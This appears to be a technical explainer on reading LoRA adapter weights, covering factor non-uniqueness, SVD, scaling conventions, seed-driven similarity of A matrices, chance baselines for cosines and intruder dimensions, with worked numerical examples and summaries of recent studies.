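# Interpreting LoRA Adapter Weights: Evidence of Learned Behaviour and Misleading Artifacts

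## What a LoRA adapter contains and how it can be read

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for fine-tuning neural networks, most often large language models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific set of texts so that it picks up a skill, style or habit. A language model works largely by multiplying vectors (lists of numbers) by weight matrices (large grids of numbers). Ordinary fine-tuning changes the numbers in these matrices directly, whereas LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called the adapter.

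Everything that fine-tuning changed is therefore in one small file, separate from the base model (the model before fine-tuning). This makes adapters tempting to study for evidence of what a model has learned, and sometimes there is little other evidence. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) note in *W2T* that many publicly shared adapters come with incomplete metadata and few details of their training. Running the adapted model shows how it behaves, but this takes a lot of compute for a large collection, and the results depend on which prompts are tried.

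The file also contains patterns left by the random numbers that training started from, the size of the adapter, a scaling constant and the format of the training prompts. Such a pattern becomes an artifact when someone mistakes it for a sign of the learned behaviour. Telling the two apart requires a control, which is a comparison where the artifact is present and the behaviour is absent, or the reverse. A few lines of algebra show where artifacts can arise.

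### The formula and the starting point

Take a single weight matrix W₀, which turns an input vector x of d_in numbers into an output vector of d_out numbers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method by replacing W₀ with

W = W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW = (α/r)BA.

The matrix A has r rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and training changes only these two. ΔW is the update to the weight matrix. The rank r is the maximum number of independent directions the adapter can use in that matrix, and α is a constant chosen before training. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, ΔW has about 16.8 million entries, but at rank 8, A and B together have only 65,536. On GPT-3, with rank 4 and adapters on two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

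A complete adapter has one such pair for every matrix the trainer chose to adapt. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which move information between tokens (the word pieces that a model processes). *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports far better results when the adapter also covers the MLP layers, which process each token separately. Even at rank 1, an adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, so examining a single matrix shows only a small part of the adapter.

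Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Hu and colleagues drew A from a Gaussian distribution, which *BaLoRA* (2026) also describes as the usual method. The widely used PEFT library instead draws A from a uniform distribution that narrows as the input size grows. The seed, a number that fixes a training run's random choices, determines the starting values of A. Since B is zero, BA is also zero, and the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model.

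Because of this initialization, a trained adapter's weights always reflect the random starting values of A as well as the training data. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, and B starts at zero, so A does not change at the first step. B does change, using a gradient that contains the random A. Both matrices change after that, though A often changes only a little. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024) found in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* that the similarity between trained A matrices depended on their starting values and hardly on the task.

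### One direction at a time

Zhu and colleagues describe factor A as extracting r features from the layer's input, and factor B as using those features to change the output. Each row of A is then a read direction, an input direction to which the adapter responds, and each column of B is a write direction, which the adapter adds to the output. The dot product of an input and a read direction is the adapter activation, which sets how much of the matching write direction is added.

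At rank 1 there is one of each. Let the read direction be a = (1, 0, −1), the write direction b = (0, 2, 1), and α/r = 1. The weight update has the numbers of b running down and those of a running across:

```
        0   0   0
ΔW  =   2   0  -2
        1   0  -1
```

For the input x = (3, 5, 1), the adapter activation is 3 − 1 = 2, so the adapter adds 2 × (0, 2, 1) = (0, 4, 2) to the output of W₀. For (1, 7, 1), the activation is 0 and the layer gives the same output as in the base model, however large the middle number is. For (1, 0, 3), the activation is −2, so the adapter subtracts (0, 4, 2). One can run a rank-1 adapter over thousands of texts, record this single number for every token, and look for what the tokens with high activations have in common.

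Even here, ΔW does not fully determine a and b. Multiplying a by ten and dividing b by ten makes every activation ten times larger but leaves ΔW unchanged. Flipping the sign of both vectors reverses the sign of every activation, again with no effect on the model. Only the line along which a points has a fixed meaning, since its length and sign are arbitrary.

### Different factors, same update

With two or more directions the freedom becomes much larger. Choose any invertible r × r matrix C. Then

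(BC)(C⁻¹A) = B(CC⁻¹)A = BA,

so the factors BC and C⁻¹A give precisely the same model as B and A. Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, and Han and colleagues both treat this as the central obstacle to processing adapter files by machine, and it is no less of an obstacle to a person looking at them.

A rank-2 case shows the damage, again with α/r = 1. In the first pair of factors the read directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with write directions (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). In the second pair the read directions are (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with write directions (3, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 0). The matrix C that leads from one to the other has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplied out, both pairs give

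```
        3   0   0
ΔW  =   0   1   0
        0   0   0
```

Suppose the first number of the input is high on legal text and the second is high on medical text. Someone reading the first pair would report that one read direction detects law and the other detects medicine. Someone reading the second pair would report that one direction detects law as opposed to medicine, which is a different finding and sounds more interesting. On the input (1, 1, 0), text that is both legal and medical, the activation for the first read direction is 1 with the first pair and 0 with the second, but the adapter adds (3, 1, 0) either way. Testing the model's behaviour cannot show which description is right, because both pairs give the same model.

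So when the rank exceeds 1, a single row of A or column of B has no fixed meaning. The space spanned by the rows of A stays the same, as does the space spanned by the columns of B.

The stored factors do, however, carry some information that ΔW lacks. *LoRA Done RITE* (Yen, Si and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual optimisers (the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes) make different updates depending on how the two factors are scaled or rotated. Two pairs that are equivalent at one moment can therefore stop being equivalent as training continues. The factors in the file thus depend on the path that training took, including its random start, but this extra information does not show what the finished model does.

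### Singular value decomposition

The obvious remedy is to analyse ΔW itself. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ,

in which the vectors v are read directions at right angles to one another, the vectors u are write directions at right angles to one another, all of them have length 1, and the singular values σ run from the largest down and never fall below zero. Both pairs of factors in the example lead to the same result: singular values 3 and 1, read directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the same two vectors as write directions.

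Han and colleagues compute the SVD of BA without building the large matrix. They split B and the transpose of A each into a matrix with perpendicular columns and a small r × r matrix (a QR decomposition), multiply the two small matrices, take the SVD of the product and rotate the result back. In their test, this took 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 73 for a direct SVD, and the results matched up to rounding error.

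Each u and its v can still change sign together, which swaps "high activation" and "low activation" unless a convention fixes the sign. Discarding the directions and keeping only the singular values doesn't solve this. Putterman and colleagues show that negating one factor leaves every singular value unchanged, even though the adapter now pushes the model the opposite way and can ruin it.

Equal singular values are a worse problem because they leave the individual directions undetermined. If ΔW doubles the first two numbers of the input and drops the third, its singular directions could be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), or (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0), or any other perpendicular pair in that plane. Close values cause nearly as much trouble in practice, because a small change in the matrix can rotate the directions a long way. The matrix with rows (2.01, 0) and (0, 1.99) has its singular directions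 along the axes. The matrix with rows (2, 0.01) and (0.01, 2) has the same singular values and differs by only 0.01 in each entry, but its directions are at 45 degrees to the axes. When two training runs produce different second and third directions with similar singular values, the right comparison is between the planes those directions span.

SVD also always returns perpendicular directions, even if the directions the model learned are not perpendicular, and no sign convention can fix this. If the layer had in some sense learned the second pair in the example (law as opposed to medicine, and then medicine), SVD would still return the first pair. The description SVD gives is nearly unique, but that doesn't prove that its parts correspond to anything a person would name.

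Hu and colleagues used this method in the paper that introduced LoRA. They trained adapters on GPT-3 at ranks 8 and 64 and measured how far the leading read directions overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the top direction overlapped by more than 0.5, and they concluded that the others might be mostly noise accumulated in training. They also found that two rank-64 runs with different seeds shared some leading directions, while two random matrices shared none. This is a good early example of a control, because the random matrices make chance an unlikely explanation for the overlap and the different seeds rule out a shared starting point. However, they decomposed only A. Pairs of factors that produce the same ΔW have the same row space for A, but the leading direction within that space can differ, so decomposing ΔW would have been a stricter test.

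### How many directions matter, and how much

An adapter of rank 64 need not use 64 directions to any serious extent. Stable rank puts a number on this: the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For singular values 10, 2 and 1 it is

(100 + 4 + 1) / 100 = 1.05,

so by this measure a rank-3 update is very nearly a rank-1 update. Three equal singular values would give 3. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant leaves the stable rank unchanged, which makes it safer than raw size for comparing adapters.

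A singular value measures the strength of the weights, but a direction's contribution to the output also depends on the inputs. Suppose the first and third singular values are 10 and 1, and typical inputs have a component of 1 along the first read direction and 20 along the third. Then the first direction contributes 10 × 1 = 10 to the output and the third contributes 1 × 20 = 20. A direction with a small singular value can therefore dominate the output on real text.

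Raw size is also misleading because BA is multiplied by a scaling factor, which varies between adapters. Under the original convention, α/r, with α = 16, the factor is 2 at rank 8 and 0.25 at rank 64. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, proposed α/√r instead, which gives 2 at rank 64. At that rank, two files with identical A and B, one saved under each convention, hold updates that differ in size by a factor of eight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists α = r and α = 2r as common choices. Under α/r, these fix the factor at 1 or 2 for every rank, which removes the correction for rank. Papers also differ in whether ΔW includes the factor. Hu and colleagues write ΔW for BA alone and apply the factor afterwards.

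The two conventions are based on different assumptions about how the r rank-1 pieces of BA add up. If the pieces all point the same way, their sum grows like r, and dividing by r keeps it steady. If they point in unrelated directions, the sum grows only like √r, and dividing by r shrinks it as the rank rises. Kalajdzievski proved that, in the limit of very large rank, only a factor proportional to 1/√r keeps both the adapter's outputs and its gradients at a stable size. He then fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 examples at ranks from 4 to 2,048. Under α/r, the gradients shrank as the rank rose and all ranks ended at a similar loss (the error that training reduces), while under α/√r, the higher ranks reached a lower loss.

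Thinking Machines also found that, early in training, learning curves under α/r scaling were so nearly identical across ranks that the team suspected a bug. The team considered this convenient because one learning rate then works for all ranks. The choice of optimiser explains part of the disagreement. Under plain gradient descent, the α/r factor scales both the gradient of B and the product BA, and the first weight update shrinks as 1/r. Adam, the optimiser generally used, rescales each step, which cancels the factor in the gradient and makes the expected first update independent of rank.

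The size of the weights in a finished adapter depends at least as much on the training recipe as on what the model learned. *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) argues that learning rate, scaling factor and initialisation all act through the magnitude of the update, and *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) derives different rules for the best learning rate depending on the initialisation and the scaling. Different recipes can even produce the same model. Thinking Machines shows that, with Adam, making A's starting values and learning rate ten times larger and α ten times smaller gives the same model at every step (apart from the effect of a tiny constant in Adam's formula). The norm of A then differs tenfold between the two adapter files, even though the models are the same.

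For one query matrix in GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured an update of size 6.91 at rank 4 and 3.57 at rank 64. Adapters of those ranks on the query matrices did about equally well on their benchmarks, so the smaller update doesn't mean the rank-64 adapter learned half as much.

### What a reading can claim

The modest claim to make from this is that an adapter's weights carry information about its training data. Testing it requires training a classifier on many adapters whose data is known, then checking its predictions on adapters it has never seen. The training recipe must vary independently of the label, so that the classifier cannot succeed by recognising the recipe. Han and colleagues ran this kind of test on attributes of the training data, with some success. The information need not concern behaviour. Putterman and colleagues mention an earlier attack that uses an adapter's singular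 values to infer how many examples it was trained on, but that number reveals nothing about what the model will say.

A more specific claim is that a particular direction corresponds to a behaviour, for instance that the adapter activation is high when the model gives harmful advice. Testing this requires texts with and without the behaviour, none of which suggested the claim in the first place. The two groups should match in topic, length and format, because otherwise a direction that responds to medical vocabulary could be mistaken for one that responds to bad medical advice. The test also needs other directions for comparison, both random ones and ones from an adapter trained on harmless data, because in a space of thousands of dimensions some direction will correlate with almost any behaviour.

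Researchers often look for such correspondences with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to express a model's activations (the vectors that pass between its layers) as sums of a few directions from a large set. People can often label a direction by reading the texts on which it is active. If a write direction lies close to an SAE direction labelled "sarcasm", that is a useful hint about what the adapter adds, but it is only a correspondence and depends on the quality of the label.

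The strongest claim is that the direction causes the behaviour. The adapted model and the base model differ only in the adapter, so if only the adapted model gives harmful advice under the same conditions, the adapter is responsible. Showing that a particular part of the adapter is responsible requires an intervention. One option is ablation, which means removing a component or direction to see whether the behaviour changes. In the rank-1 example, this would mean setting the activation of 2 to zero, so that (0, 4, 2) no longer reaches the output. Another option is to add a steering vector, a fixed vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. A write direction can be used as a steering vector in the base model, with no adapter present.

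Removing a component and adding a direction both need controls. Removing a large component can damage the model in general, and harmful advice may then disappear only because the model can no longer write coherent sentences, so experiments must check that other abilities survive. A large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes, so every steering experiment should also test random vectors of the same length. The two tests can disagree without either being wrong. Adding a direction may be enough to produce the behaviour while removing it changes little, because the adapter adds something similar in another layer.

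## Whether similar A matrices show shared knowledge or a shared starting point

Adapters trained on different tasks often end up with nearly the same A matrix. It is tempting to conclude that A holds what the tasks have in common, and two methods rely on that conclusion. HydraLoRA (Tian and colleagues, 2024) trains one adapter for several tasks, with a single A for all of them and several B matrices:

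ΔW = w₁B₁A + w₂B₂A + … + wₙBₙA,

where the weights w depend on the input. FedSA-LoRA (Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a method for federated fine-tuning, in which several clients (hospitals, for example) train on private data and a server combines the results. Each client sends the server its A and keeps its B.

Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, propose that the similarity comes from a shared starting point rather than shared knowledge. Adapters trained with the same seed start from the same random A, and if training changes A only a little, the matrices will still be similar at the end, whatever the tasks were.

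### Varying the seed and the task separately

Zhu and colleagues had already run the experiment that separates the two explanations. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on one GLUE benchmark task with five different seeds, on four tasks with the same seed, and on four tasks with different seeds. Ban and Ji used the same design on LLaMA2-7B, with classification and summarisation examples from the Dolly-15K instruction dataset.

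Because the factors are not unique, Ban and Ji used principal angles to compare the subspaces that the matrices span rather than their entries. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to those already chosen in each subspace. Their score is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for dissimilar ones. Zhu and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which also finds the best-matching combinations of two sets of vectors.

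| Seed | Task | A (both papers) | B (Zhu and colleagues) | B (Ban and Ji) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Dissimilar | Similar | Fairly similar |
| Same | Different | Similar | Dissimilar | Fairly similar |
| Different | Different | Dissimilar | Dissimilar | Fairly similar |

A shared starting point explains why the A matrices are similar. If shared knowledge were the cause, two runs on the same task would match best, but they match only when they also share a seed. The two papers agree about A but disagree about whether B matrices from different tasks resemble each other, and the gradients may explain the disagreement.

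### Why A can stay close to its start

Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted weight matrix W. It has the same shape as W, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that entry of W rises. A small change in the two factors changes BA by (change in B)A + B(change in A). Writing s for the scaling factor α/r, the chain rule then gives

gradient of B = s G Aᵀ

gradient of A = s Bᵀ G.

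As B starts at zero, the first step of plain gradient descent, with learning rate η, changes only B, to B₁ = −ηsG₀A₀ᵀ. At the second step the gradient of A contains B₁, which is itself proportional to η, so

A₂ = A₀ + η²s² A₀G₀ᵀG₁.

The first change in B is proportional to η and the first change in A to η², which is far smaller at ordinary learning rates. While A remains near its start, the weight update after one step is

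ΔW = −ηs² G₀A₀ᵀA₀.

So the update contains only the part of the gradient that lies along the read directions A happened to start with. A rank-1 case with η = s = 1 shows how much this matters. Two runs have the same data and therefore the same gradient, but one starts with the read direction (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1):

```
      3  1
G  =  2  4

                     -3  0                         0 -1
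ΔW from (1, 0)  =    -2  0     ΔW from (0, 1)  =   0 -4
```

Both updates reduce the loss, at least for small steps, but no entry is non-zero in both. Someone comparing the read directions would conclude that the two runs had learned to respond to different features of the input, even though the runs differed only in their random initialization.

The write directions in this example, (−3, −2) and (−1, −4), have a cosine of 0.74. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The write directions are similar because each column of B is a combination of the columns of G, whichever A the run began with. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that B matrices from one task are similar across seeds. Across tasks, the similarity of B should depend on whether the tasks push the layer's output in similar directions. The two Dolly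 tasks both ask for written answers to instructions, so they may push the output in more similar directions than the GLUE tasks do. This is a guess, and the two papers also used different models and similarity measures.

### What Adam changes

The η² argument applies to plain gradient descent but not to Adam. Adam divides a running average of each entry's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so each entry moves by roughly the learning rate even when its gradient is tiny. The first step still leaves A unchanged because A's gradient is zero. At the second step, with Adam's usual settings, an entry of A moves by about three quarters of the learning rate if its gradient is large compared with the small constant in Adam's denominator.

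A small gradient is therefore not enough to keep A near its starting values under Adam. A can still stay relatively close to them because its entries start out sizeable, whereas B's start at zero, and because steps that keep changing sign cancel out. With the PEFT library's default initialization and an input of 4,096 numbers, the entries of A lie between −1/64 and 1/64, with a typical size of about 0.009. At a learning rate of 0.0002, an entry that always moved in the same direction would change by that typical size in about 45 steps. Whether A stays near its start depends on the training run and has to be measured.

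Ban and Ji compared the A and B matrices of their summarisation adapter with their earlier states. A remained highly similar throughout training, while B changed a great deal. When they split each column of the two matrices into a length and a direction, they found that A changed mostly in length and that B accounted for nearly all the change in direction. The comparison somewhat exaggerates B's change in direction. B has no direction at the start, so Ban and Ji took their "before" checkpoint from the second step, when B had barely begun to form and its direction was almost bound to change later. This problem doesn't affect their result for A.

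### A random A can still be useful

An A that has barely moved isn't a sign of failed training. Zhu and colleagues show why with an extreme case. Suppose the inputs to a layer vary in only r dimensions, so that every input has the form x = Fn, where F is a fixed matrix and n holds r numbers. Let A* and B* be the best trained factors and Q a random matrix with r rows. As long as QF is invertible, which it almost always is, the choice

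B = B*A*F(QF)⁻¹

gives BQx = B*A*x for every input. The adapter with a random, untrained A then produces exactly the outputs of the trained one. Real inputs vary in more than r dimensions and the match is no longer exact, but Zhu and colleagues found that freezing a random A and training only B performed about as well as training both. Freezing a random B and training only A performed worse, because most of the outputs the layer needs are then out of reach.

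HydraLoRA's design can therefore work even if its original justification is wrong, because one random A can serve many tasks without holding anything they share. Sharing A lowered performance only slightly in Ban and Ji's comparison on LLaMA2-7B. Their alternative, which uses several A matrices and one shared B, beat HydraLoRA by an average of 0.68 points on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100.

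A row of A may be a random vector that B was trained to use, which makes the row harder to interpret. Texts that activate it strongly may well have something in common, since even a random direction responds more to some texts than to others, but the direction may not come from training. Comparing the row with its starting value would show how much training changed it. Few published adapters include their starting weights, though a known seed and software version can be enough to recreate them.

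### What clients gain from sharing A or B

Ban and Ji tested the knowledge explanation more directly in a federated setting, where eight clients each trained on a different language task from the FLAN dataset. The clients shared only their A matrices through the server in one condition and only their B matrices in the other. Ban and Ji then scored every client on all the tasks, including those it had not trained on.

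| Ranks across clients | Sharing A | Sharing B |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 44.30 | 66.32 |
| Different | 40.76 | 50.30 |

If A held the common knowledge, sharing it should have helped the clients with one another's tasks at least as much as sharing B. With equal ranks, sharing A scored 22 points lower. The scoring probably accounts for part of that gap, since a client that keeps its B private has few ways to learn a task it never trained on. The gains from sharing B were much smaller in Ban and Ji's overall comparison with FedSA-LoRA, at 1.26 points with equal ranks and 1.96 with unequal ranks. The experiment is good evidence that sharing B passes on more of what the clients learned, but it doesn't show that A contains nothing they learned.

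They found a related problem when several tasks train one A together, as in HydraLoRA. The gradient of A is then a sum with one term for each B. On commonsense reasoning data, these terms often pointed in opposing directions, so the total gradient was close to zero. A shared A may therefore be even less likely than a separate one to learn what the tasks have in common.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

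Calling two A matrices "dissimilar" requires a figure for chance. Take a random vector of length 1 in a space of d dimensions. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry each of them averages 1/d. Projecting the vector onto a fixed subspace of r dimensions keeps r of these squared coordinates (choosing the axes to suit the subspace), so the squared length of the projection averages r/d. A second random subspace has r perpendicular directions, and the same average applies to each. The mean squared cosine of the principal angles between two random r-dimensional subspaces is therefore

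r/d.

For r = 16 and d = 4,096, the overlap expected by chance is 0.0039. Some papers report the square root of the overlap, which raises the chance value to about 0.0625. A reported value of 0.06 is therefore about 15 times chance if it is the overlap itself, but close to chance if it is the square root.

The same ratio appears in comparisons of whole weight updates. The usual measure treats each update as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the lists, so it depends only on ΔW, not on the choice of factors. *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) considers the cosine expected between two adapters that receive identical gradients but start from independent A matrices that hardly move. Each update is then proportional to GP, where P projects onto r random directions out of d. The projection keeps a share r/d of the squared size of G. The inner product of the two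 updates is about (r/d)² times the squared size of G, because a component has to survive both projections. Dividing the inner product by the squared size of each projected update gives a cosine of about r/d.

Two adapters with different seeds could therefore learn the same thing from the same data and still have a cosine of 0.002 (at rank 8 with 4,096 inputs). With a shared A, the same gradients would give a cosine of 1. A low cosine between adapters with different seeds is not evidence that they learned different things. Cosines from a shared-seed collection also can't be meaningfully compared with cosines from a different-seed collection.

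Unrelated updates give a separate baseline. If both factors are random, the cosine averages zero and varies very little by chance because the lists are so long. A cosine can easily be far above this baseline and still be no higher than r/d.

### Why reported cosines range from 0.424 to 0.0066

Both baselines help interpret two recent results that look incompatible. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.424 between adapters trained with different seeds on the same task and backbone (the pretrained model an adapter is for). Pulici and colleagues report 0.0066 across adapters for 150 documents.

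The higher figure, 0.424, comes from image models. Watanabe and colleagues used seven versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The versions share an architecture but differ in their pretraining data. For each version, they trained rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices for eight image-classification tasks, with three seeds per task, producing 168 adapters. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) further analysed the same adapters, so its 0.424 figure is not an independent confirmation. The mean cosine fell to 0.0142 when only the task changed, and to 0.0002, about the level of random updates, when only the CLIP version changed.

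All seven backbones used the same three seeds, so about a third of the pairs from different backbones probably started from the same A. Their updates were still almost perpendicular on average. A shared start makes the A matrices similar, but the whole updates are similar only if the gradients are similar too.

Pulici and colleagues trained one rank-8 adapter on each of 150 Wikipedia articles, adapting all seven kinds of projection matrix in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosines between the adapters' updates lay between 0.004 and 0.013 for all 11,175 pairs. Random updates of the same shapes would have a mean cosine of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.00002, so even the lowest cosine was far above chance. The mean was nearly four times 0.0018, the value expected if the adapters had identical gradients but independent A matrices that stayed near their starting values. Pulici and colleagues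 infer that the A matrices had moved towards input directions that the adapters share. This is plausible because every adapter was trained on the same instruction template.

A third case is *Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* (2026), an unreviewed draft dated 8 September with several results still marked as pending. It builds on *Persona Cartography* (2026), a separate paper on adapters trained for five broad personality traits. The draft describes 134 rank-64 adapters on the language model Qwen3.5-4B, one for each trait adjective, such as "shy" or "generous". Retraining 40 of them on the same data with a second seed gave a mean cosine of only 0.018 between the two adapters for the same trait.

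| Adapters compared | Seeds | r/d | Mean cosine | Cosine divided by r/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, same backbone and task | Different | 0.021 | 0.424 | 20 |
| CLIP, same backbone, different tasks | Same for a third of pairs | 0.021 | 0.0142 | 0.7 |
| Qwen, same trait | Different | 0.025 | 0.018 | 0.7 |
| Llama, different documents | Different | 0.0018 | 0.0066 | 3.7 |

The gap between 0.424 and 0.0066 is a factor of 64. Part of it comes from dimensions, because r/d is almost twelve times larger for the CLIP adapters. The data matter at least as much, since changing the task lowers the cosine thirtyfold within the CLIP collection, where rank, width and optimiser settings stay the same. Multiplying these two factors would predict an even larger gap than the one observed. The shared template probably partly explains why the observed gap is smaller, by making the document adapters more alike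 than adapters for, say, street numbers and satellite photographs.

Training on the same data with a new seed gave a cosine of 0.424 for the CLIP adapters and 0.018 for the personality adapters. Neither dimensions nor data can explain the gap, because the r/d values are close and each comparison kept the data the same. The personality result would be expected if A had stayed near its random start. The CLIP result is twenty times too high for that explanation, so training must have turned those adapters towards common read directions. Kawamoto and colleagues prove that runs from independent starts should have a positive average cosine, because each moves downhill along the same initial gradient. But their proof concerns a simplified form of gradient descent, excludes the optimiser they used, and sets no minimum size, so both 0.018 and 0.424 are consistent with it.

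The number of training steps alone is a poor explanation for the difference between the CLIP and document adapters. The CLIP adapters trained for about 4,700 steps on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, compared with 500 steps for the document adapters, but their learning rate was twenty times lower. Adding up the learning rates over a whole run gives a rough limit on how far Adam can move any entry of A. This limit is about 0.02 for MNIST and 0.05 for the documents, so the document adapters could move further, both in absolute terms and relative to their starting values. The size and variety of the training data, the objective and the model may all matter, but none of these projects varied them one at a time. One way to find out with little compute would be to train two seeds on the same data and record the cosine at regular intervals.

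### What small cosines can still reveal

Differences between pairs can be meaningful even when the mean cosine is close to zero. Pulici and colleagues compared the overlap between two adapters' write directions with the similarity of the two articles. The correlation was 0.122, so document similarity explained about 1.5% of the variance in overlap. This was well above chance, but too weak to support conclusions about any particular pair.

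Their distance between whole updates did better, reaching a rank correlation of 0.242 with the distance between the articles. This distance depends only on the average cosine, so the same correlation applies to the ranking of those tiny values between 0.004 and 0.013. Of each adapter's six nearest neighbours, 71% came from the same subject area, such as law or medicine, compared with 16% by chance.

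To check what this similarity reflected, Pulici and colleagues trained adapters on the questions from one article and the text of another. The distances between adapters correlated with the text (0.217) but barely with the questions (0.033). This makes sense because most of the words in each training example came from the article text, and it is good evidence that the weights reflect that text. It is weaker evidence that the adapters share useful knowledge. In a test with 30 articles, the adapter nearest in weight space was no better than a random one at filling in facts from the article, although the test was too small to rule out a fairly large advantage.

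Kawamoto and colleagues got a much clearer result when they used cosines to identify an adapter's backbone. They compared each adapter only with others trained on different tasks and with different seeds, and still identified the backbone correctly for all 168, so the seed cannot explain the result. Accuracy on the same test was only 26% with the norms of the updates and 24% with singular values, where guessing would give 14%. When references for the same task were available, the norms also gave the right backbone for every adapter, and all three measures looked equally good.

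### Controls in the personality project

All 134 adapters in the main personality collection started from the same A matrix. The draft applies factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that explain the similarities within a collection, and finds five. They partly match the Big Five, a standard set of human personality dimensions, with agreement scores between 0.41 and 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. The draft gives 0.85 as the usual threshold for a fair match. A sceptic might suspect that any collection with the same starting point, prompts and training objective would contain five factors.

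The project trained two further collections of 100 adapters to check this. In the shuffled collection, half of each trait's training pairs had the preferred and rejected answers swapped, which removes any consistent trait but keeps the starting point, the prompts and the objective. Factor analysis found no factors in this collection, so the shared setup does not produce the structure without consistent training data.

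The permuted collection kept each dataset intact but assigned it to the wrong trait name. It produced eight factors, whose agreement with the Big Five labels was no better than chance. When the analysis identified each adapter by the data it had actually trained on, the original factors returned almost perfectly. Personality in weight space's *Geometry* page reports that, in the same controls, 11 principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of the real collection exceeded the shuffled baseline and none exceeded the permuted one. Mislabelled adapters therefore have just as much structure as correctly labelled ones, so the evidence for the trait labels has to come from how well they match the structure.

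The second seed tested whether the arrangement depended on one random start. Each of the 40 retrained adapters had its own original as its nearest neighbour among the 134, and the pattern of cosines between traits was almost the same for both seeds, with a correlation of 0.997. *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* preserves an early warning from the project's code that the directions do not transfer between seeds, because the cosine for the same trait was only about 0.017. But that value is close to the r/d of 0.025 that two independent starts would produce anyway, and it is higher than the value for different traits, which was about 0.0013.

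## Singular vectors that appear under LoRA and not under full fine-tuning

Just as two adapters can differ only because of their seeds, a model trained with LoRA can differ from a fully fine-tuned one only because of the training method, even if both do the task equally well. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) looks for such differences by comparing the SVD of whole weight matrices before training (W₀) and after it (W = W₀ + ΔW). LoRA introduced strong singular vectors unlike any of those in W₀, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning almost never introduced them.

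### Finding an intruder dimension

The procedure takes the k singular vectors of W with the largest singular values, usually ten, and computes the cosine of each with every singular vector of W₀. A vector is an intruder dimension if its highest cosine is below a threshold ε. A model's count is the total across all its weight matrices. The published algorithm compares write directions and uses signed cosines, but the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the absolute value is safer. No single threshold separates a new vector from a changed old one, so Shuttleworth and colleagues repeated the count over a range of thresholds.

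A small example shows how one strong rank-1 term creates an intruder dimension:

```
      4  0  0  0            5  5  5  5           9  5  5  5
W₀ =  0  3  0  0     ΔW =   5  5  5  5     W =   5  8  5  5
      0  0  2  0            5  5  5  5           5  5  7  5
      0  0  0  1            5  5  5  5           5  5  5  6
```

The singular vectors of W₀ lie along the four axes, with singular values 4, 3, 2 and 1. ΔW has a single non-zero singular value, 20, and its read and write directions are both (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The strongest singular vector of W is about (0.54, 0.51, 0.49, 0.46), with a singular value of 22.6. These four components are also its cosines with the singular vectors of W₀. All are below ε = 0.6, so it is an intruder dimension. The other three singular vectors of W each have a cosine of at least 0.7 with a singular vector of W₀.

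An unfamiliar direction becomes an intruder dimension only if the update is large enough. If every 5 in ΔW were 0.05, the update would have the same direction, but the strongest singular vector of W would have a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the old one.

Any vector in n dimensions has an absolute cosine of at least 1/√n with one of the axes. This minimum is 0.5 in four dimensions but only about 0.016 for n = 4,096, where a random vector's highest absolute cosine is typically about 0.06. Shuttleworth and colleagues point out that adding a random rank-1 term, without any training data, should therefore create an intruder dimension once the term is stronger than the largest singular value of W₀.

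### Where intruder dimensions appeared

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64. The two methods reached similar accuracy. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, LoRA scored between 86.8% and 87.4%, and full fine-tuning scored 87.5%. They also examined public versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions and of LLaMA2-7B trained on mathematics or code.

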